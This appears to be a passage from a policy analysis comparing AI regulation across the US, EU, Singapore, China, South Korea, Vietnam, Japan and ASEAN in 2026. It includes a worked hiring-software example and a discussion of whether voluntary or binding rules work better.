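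Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The main dispute was whether federal law should override state law. A June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override targeted state laws on developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock considered the draft the best federal safety framework so far, but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

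By December the politics had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
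- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent evaluators, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. All three address the most advanced models, so even if Congress passed one, the US would still not have a horizontal law like the EU's.

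### Arguments about the American approach

American law deals with many harms through the courts after they happen. A judge can hold a company responsible for discrimination without deciding whether its software counts as AI, so lawmakers don't have to predict every use of the technology. States can try different rules, and Congress can copy those that work. The White House can also move quickly, as when it agreed on dates with the six companies about two months after the accord.

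The US has most of the leading AI developers. Many people credit light regulation for this, but the US also has more venture capital and computing power than Europe, and technology companies that are older than any AI law. The EU's high-risk duties haven't taken effect, so they can't have directly burdened European developers. The prospect of them may have discouraged some investment, though it is hard to say how much.

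The obvious drawback is that a company operating nationwide may face different definitions, notices and audits from state to state. It can sometimes follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which works for publishing a safety framework but less well when states require different audits of the same product. Congress could fix this by replacing state laws with a federal one, but if that law were weaker, companies would have simpler rules while the public would have less protection.

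Reversals between administrations are probably the bigger problem, since a company can look up the laws of 50 states but can't predict the next president's rules. Statutes such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlast any administration, but their enforcement can change. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. Much AI discrimination is likely to be of this kind, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

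Like the US, Singapore avoids a horizontal AI law, but it has one national government, which has built on the same published guidance since 2019 and wrote it for ordinary businesses. The US has comparable guidance in NIST's framework, but the White House has lately concentrated on a few developers and on cybersecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the June order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Although there is no federal AI law, American companies face binding state AI laws and a much greater risk of lawsuits than companies in Singapore.

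### Screening job applicants under the three models

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and rejects those who rank low. The table compares the employer's legal position in Berlin, New York City and Singapore in December 2026.

| | Berlin | New York City | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employer must do | Obey data protection and equality law, including limits on fully automated decisions | Obey discrimination law, get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants | Obey data protection law |
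| What it is only advised to do | Prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties | Follow NIST's framework | Follow the Model AI Governance Framework, use AI Verify and follow fair-hiring guidelines |
| Who checks | The data protection authority and, from December 2027, an AI authority | A city agency, the federal employment commission and the courts | The PDPC for personal data and the Ministry of Manpower for fair hiring |
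| What a rejected applicant can do | Ask for human review of a fully automated decision, complain, or sue for discrimination | Complain, or sue for discrimination | Complain to the PDPC or the fair-hiring body |

The AI Act classes this software as high-risk, but its duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply to the Berlin employer. For now the GDPR matters more. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an employer whose recruiters simply approve the software's ranking may be breaking the law.

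From December 2027 the developer will have to examine its training data for bias and document how the software works. The employer will have to put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which should make the bias checks easier. An applicant will be able to ask what part the software played and what the main reasons for the decision were.

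New York City has enforced its audit rule since July 2023, so the New York employer currently has more duties specific to hiring software than the Berlin employer, contrary to the usual contrast. But enforcement has been weak. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while state auditors who looked at the same companies in 2025 found at least 17 possible breaches. In a state without such a law, the employer would have no duty to audit the software.

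American applicants can also go to court. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, saying its software helped reject him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge let his age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Cases like this can cost a company far more than New York's fines of up to $1,500 per violation, but they are slow, and most applicants never learn that software rejected them.

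In Singapore, the employer could use the Model Framework's grid to decide whether a recruiter should review every rejection, and nobody would check its decision. Data protection law lets employers withhold opinions that they keep only to judge whether someone is suitable for a job, so an applicant might never see the ranking. The fair-hiring guidelines have more force than most soft law, because the Ministry of Manpower can bar employers who breach them from hiring foreign workers.

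Singapore's Parliament passed the Workplace Fairness Act in 2025, and the government plans to bring it into force by the end of 2027. The Act will strengthen job applicants' rights by letting them bring claims for discrimination on grounds such as age, sex, race and disability, whether or not the employer used AI. Employers with fewer than 25 staff will be exempt at first. Such a law is compatible with light-touch governance.

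## Whether the contrast between Asia, Europe and America holds

Most of the evidence that Asian governments prefer voluntary rules comes from Singapore and ASEAN. But China, South Korea and Vietnam have binding rules on AI, and Japan has an AI statute without penalties.

### Is Asia light-touch?

| | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for companies | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Separate binding rules on algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels, the first from 2022 | Register algorithms, pass security assessments, control content, label AI output | Suspension, and fines under older laws (up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover for privacy breaches) |
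| South Korea | AI Basic Act in force since 22 January 2026 | Tell users about AI, label its output, manage the risks of high-impact and very advanced systems | Up to 30 million won (about $20,400), mostly deferred for at least a year |
| Vietnam | AI law in force since 1 March 2026, with time until 2027 for older systems | Classify systems, notify the ministry, assess high-risk systems, label AI output, report serious incidents | Suspension, recall, compensation, and fines set by decree |
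| Japan | AI Promotion Act fully in force since 1 September 2025 | Cooperate with government policy | None |
| Singapore | No horizontal AI law | Obey laws on privacy, online harms, elections and particular sectors | Depend on the statute (up to 10 percent of Singapore turnover for privacy breaches) |

China, Asia's biggest economy, is the largest exception to the claim that the region regulates AI lightly. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the Chinese public. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data and keep out content that the state forbids. If a service could sway public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules are mandatory, though they differ from the EU's in that much of their purpose is censorship.

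Japan's law is the best evidence on the other side. It set up an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance, but the law doesn't let them fine anyone. Having an AI statute therefore doesn't by itself show that a country has moved beyond soft law.

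**South Korea.** The AI Basic Act is a horizontal law. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* explains that companies must tell users in advance about generative or high-impact AI, and may have to label images, video and audio that people could mistake for real. High-impact AI is AI that could seriously affect people's safety or basic rights in certain fields, such as lending, hiring and medicine. Its operators need risk management plans, human oversight and records. Separate safety duties apply to very advanced models that meet several criteria, including training that used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they are large enough, for instance if they have a million daily users in the country.

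Unlike the EU's Act, the Korean law bans no uses of AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, and its penalties are mild, with a maximum fine of 30 million won. The EU's maximum for most breaches is hundreds of times higher. The science ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the ministry as wanting an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

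More of the Act is about promoting AI than regulating it. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 17 articles in the chapter on developing AI technology and industry, while six articles elsewhere set out the main duties of companies. Counting articles is a crude measure, but the ministry also describes its approach as "minimum regulation".

Vietnam's law is closer to the European model. The *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (LuatVietnam's English translation, 2025) requires providers to classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and to notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting a high- or medium-risk system into service. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment. An outside body must certify some of them, and providers can assess the rest themselves.

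The law bans certain uses of AI, including deepfakes that systematically deceive people and cause serious harm. It also bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order, which gives the state broad discretion to police speech.

Vietnam goes further than the EU AI Act on compensation. If a high-risk system causes damage, the company using it must compensate the victim, even if the company followed every rule. The exceptions are damage the victim caused on purpose, and emergencies or events beyond anyone's control. The company can recover the money from the developer only if the two have agreed to that.

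In August 2026 Vietnam's government listed 46 high-risk systems. The law firm Morrison Foerster counts 31 in transport, seven concerning ethnicity and religion, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in litigation. Employment isn't on the list, so software that ranks job applicants isn't subject to the strictest duties, although the EU classes it as high-risk. High-risk systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in education, healthcare and banking.

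The law leaves the size of fines to the government. A new decree, which applies from 22 December, caps them at 200 million dong (under $8,000) for organisations in the digital technology industry, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026), a report in the government's newspaper. The keywords of Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) include "AI violations", which suggests but doesn't confirm that the decree covers breaches of the AI law. If it does, a large company would have more to fear from a suspension or a compensation claim than from a fine.

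**Singapore's binding laws.** Singapore relies on statutes more than its reputation suggests. Lim How Khang describes existing law as an "enforced floor" beneath the voluntary guidance:

- The Personal Data Protection Act applies to AI that uses personal data. The PDPC has published its enforcement decisions since 2016, and imposed penalties totalling S$1 million over a data breach at the health group SingHealth.
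- The Online Criminal Harms Act lets authorities give orders to online platforms. They told Meta to act against impersonation scams in September 2025, and had sent three more directives to Meta, Apple and Google by early 2026.
- A 2024 law bans deepfakes of candidates in online election advertising. Parliament passed it in about five weeks. Courts can fine a social media company up to S$1 million for ignoring an order to remove such material.
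- The Protection from Scams Act 2025 lets police order banks to restrict a customer's account if they have reason to believe the customer is about to pay a scammer.

Some of the evidence for strict enforcement has little to do with AI. Lim How Khang cites S$27.45 million in penalties that the financial regulator imposed on nine institutions in July 2025, but those were for weak controls against money laundering. Lim How Khang also concedes that existing laws may not reach a fault in an underlying model or a cyberattack from abroad, because there may be no company in Singapore to hold responsible.

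A company that misuses personal data in an AI system risks a much larger fine in Singapore than any under South Korea's AI law, though South Korea's own privacy law also has far larger fines than its AI law. Counting AI statutes is therefore a misleading measure of how strictly a country regulates AI. The claim about Asia is still correct in that Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and perhaps Vietnam, have avoided large fines written specially for AI. They differ from the EU in this respect, but by less than the contrast between voluntary and binding rules implies.

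### Does voluntary guidance change what companies do?

There appears to be no public count of the companies that have completed AI Verify's checks or follow the Model AI Governance Framework. In 2023 IMDA said that more than 50 companies had shown interest in AI Verify's international pilot, but this does not mean that they used it. A count would be hard to make because companies can use the software privately.

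The Global AI Assurance Pilot can't show whether testing improves AI systems, because it had no comparison group of companies that went without testing. To learn this, researchers could record the faults that testers find and how many the companies fix. They could also compare similar companies that did and did not take part.

No known study measures whether AI Verify, the Model Framework or the ASEAN Guide has reduced harm from AI. There is also none for the EU's high-risk duties, which haven't started, or for South Korea's Act, which is less than a year old. Supporters of voluntary rules and supporters of binding ones are therefore relying mostly on predictions.

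There is better evidence that guidance influences governments. Brunei issued its own voluntary AI guide in 2025 and cited the ASEAN Guide as a key source, according to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, an analysis from a Singapore research institute. Singapore's influence on the ASEAN Guide was just as direct. Neither case shows how guidance affects what companies do, such as how a bank in Brunei uses its lending model.

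Guidance can also gain force when others insist on it. Lim How Khang expects insurers, government buyers and corporate customers to ask for evidence of good practice until it is effectively required, and notes that some contracts and regulated sectors already demand it. Singapore's health regulator offers a more direct incentive by exempting selected public hospitals from the usual licensing and registration for AI medical software they have developed, provided that they keep clinicians in charge, attest to the software's quality and notify the regulator before using it. A hospital that ignores those conditions loses the exemption, which makes the arrangement more promising than guidance alone.

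South Korea offers a rough comparison, because its law is binding but the ministry is deferring most fines. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online requests for advice, 212 of them about transparency duties, as 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. The law has prompted some companies to ask what they must do, but 461 requests is few for an economy of that size, and companies that ask for advice don't necessarily comply. A binding rule also doesn't guarantee much when enforcement is weak, as New York City's hiring audits show.

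So the evidence supports the claim that Singapore and ASEAN chose voluntary rules, but it doesn't yet show that voluntary rules work.

### Does binding law cost innovation?

Critics have warned that South Korea's AI Act could burden businesses. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argued in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) that blunt regulatory mandates could undermine the Act's support for industry. When the law took effect, start-ups complained of vague language and feared that compliance would hold them back, Ynetnews reported in *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, asked for 19 changes. 박 (2026) reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* that businesses objected to applying the same rules to AI used only inside a company as to services offered to customers.

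Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at a large Seoul firm, has almost the opposite worry, that some businesses using AI could avoid the law's requirements. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), Kang gives the example of a lender that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. Because the law applies to businesses that "provide" AI, the lender could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally, so it needn't even tell applicants about the AI. Kang wants the law to rule out that reading.

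If a business lobby thinks the law is too strict on internal AI and a lawyer fears that it may not cover internal AI at all, the law is badly drafted. Companies then pay for legal advice that protects nobody. Parliament could reduce that cost by making the law clearer without weakening it.

None of these complaints measures lost investment or abandoned products, and neither do the European Commission's early cost estimates. The EU's postponement is weak evidence that its high-risk duties cost too much, because the technical standards were late. The delay does show that detailed rules are hard to put into practice. South Korea's grace period and Vietnam's transition dates point to the same difficulty.

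China is a useful test because its binding rules are older. Its AI industry has grown quickly under them. Chinese models rose from 13 percent of global usage at the start of 2025 to around 30 percent by the end, according to an estimate in Fulcrum. Many were cheaper than their competitors, and developers could download and adapt them. China also has a huge home market and strong state support, and its industry might have grown even faster with fewer rules. But its example suggests that a country can have both binding AI law and a successful AI industry.

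A law can also offset some of the burden it creates. Vietnam's law promises start-ups and small firms free self-assessment tools, vouchers for computing power and help with the cost of conformity assessments. Companies can test products under official supervision, and regulators may then accept the results as a conformity assessment or relax some duties. How much this helps will depend on funding, but it makes the choice between innovation and regulation less stark than either side tends to suggest.

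In 김's report, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service in Seoul, thinks the Korean law deals too little with compensation and with accidents caused by AI agents, but also wants the government to assess the social and economic effects of new rules before legislating. Without such assessments, nobody can say whether Asian restraint or European strictness has had better economic results.

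### Are the models converging?

Vietnam's AI law is the strongest evidence of European influence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says many of the law's concepts are taken from the EU AI Act, and IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls it a clear case of the Brussels effect, the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad.

Vietnam's drafters looked to South Korea and Japan as well as the EU. According to Fulcrum, they used fewer risk categories than the EU and kept banned uses outside the classification. Thailand also started with the EU AI Act as a template, but its draft law made little progress for two years while officials adapted it to local conditions. They now propose to let each sector's regulator decide which uses are high-risk. Indonesia has planned a similar division of labour under a presidential regulation.

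Fulcrum concludes that Southeast Asian governments adapt foreign models to their own priorities and institutions, much as Access Partnership predicted in 2023. China's approach has attracted less interest, perhaps because governments in the region don't want to be caught up in its rivalry with the United States. But they may not have a free choice. A trade agreement that Malaysia signed with Washington in October 2025 discourages it from preferential economic cooperation with countries that threaten essential American interests.

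This mixing weakens the idea of one Asian approach more than China's example does, because China could be treated as a special case. Vietnam and Singapore belong to the same regional bloc and endorsed the same voluntary guide, but still chose different kinds of law.

South Korea is still deciding how strict to be. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the government designate and manage models that threaten national security. Another would extend the high-impact rules to AI that assigns work to employees. A third would remove the label requirement for simple edits such as colour correction. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the national AI strategy committee decided in November to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones,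 except in defence and security. This is close to Singapore's reliance on existing laws.

The EU has postponed its strictest AI requirements, and the latest bills in the US Congress would create a federal AI regulator. Singapore is studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

The rules increasingly look alike. The EU, China, South Korea and Vietnam all require labels on at least some AI-generated content. The EU, South Korea and Vietnam also impose extra duties for riskier systems. South Korea uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as California's law on advanced models. A company can therefore reuse much of its paperwork across borders, but penalties and outside checks still differ greatly, so it can't assume that one country's approval will satisfy another.

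### Should ASEAN have binding rules?

Trajano (2025), in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, argues that ASEAN should start moving towards binding rules, with Singapore in the lead. Trajano says voluntary guidance gave poorer members time to catch up, but it leaves gaps for bad actors and makes disputes over AI harder to resolve. Clear laws, Trajano argues, would protect people and reassure investors. Trajano adds that Singapore has shown with its Cybersecurity Act that it can enforce technology law, and that it may set a bad example if it holds back.

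When Trajano wrote in September 2025, no ASEAN member had a dedicated, binding AI law. Vietnam passed one three months later, without waiting for Singapore. This supports the argument in one respect, because it shows that a Southeast Asian government with far less money than Singapore is willing to legislate. But if other members now write their own laws, ASEAN will have to reconcile several sets of binding duties, which is harder than agreeing on principles.

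A regional AI law would face considerable practical obstacles. ASEAN has no parliament that could pass one, as Trajano acknowledges. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no personal data protection law in early 2026, according to Fulcrum, and enforced cybersecurity rules weakly. A regional law would require these governments to inspect AI systems before they can protect the data that go into them. The argument about capacity that Lim May-Ann and her co-authors made in 2024 is still strong for these countries, though it no longer applies to Vietnam.

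The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests starting with a regional review of how members apply the ASEAN principles, which would require no new law. It also wants each member to have a national AI office, with money and technical help for those that need it. Without these steps, it expects the voluntary approach to become less important as members align with Europe, America or China. A review would at least provide some of the missing evidence on whether the ASEAN Guide has any effect.

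Mutual recognition of AI assessments may be more achievable than a shared law. Vietnam's law encourages working with other countries to accept each other's conformity assessments. The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a trade pact due for signature in late 2026, could also help. Lim How Khang expects its cooperation on AI to be non-binding, but thinks its provisions on common standards and data flows could lead members to accept each other's tests if the final text covers AI evaluation. A developer in Singapore could then use its AI Verify results in Vietnam, if Vietnam decided that a voluntary test could satisfy a legal requirement.
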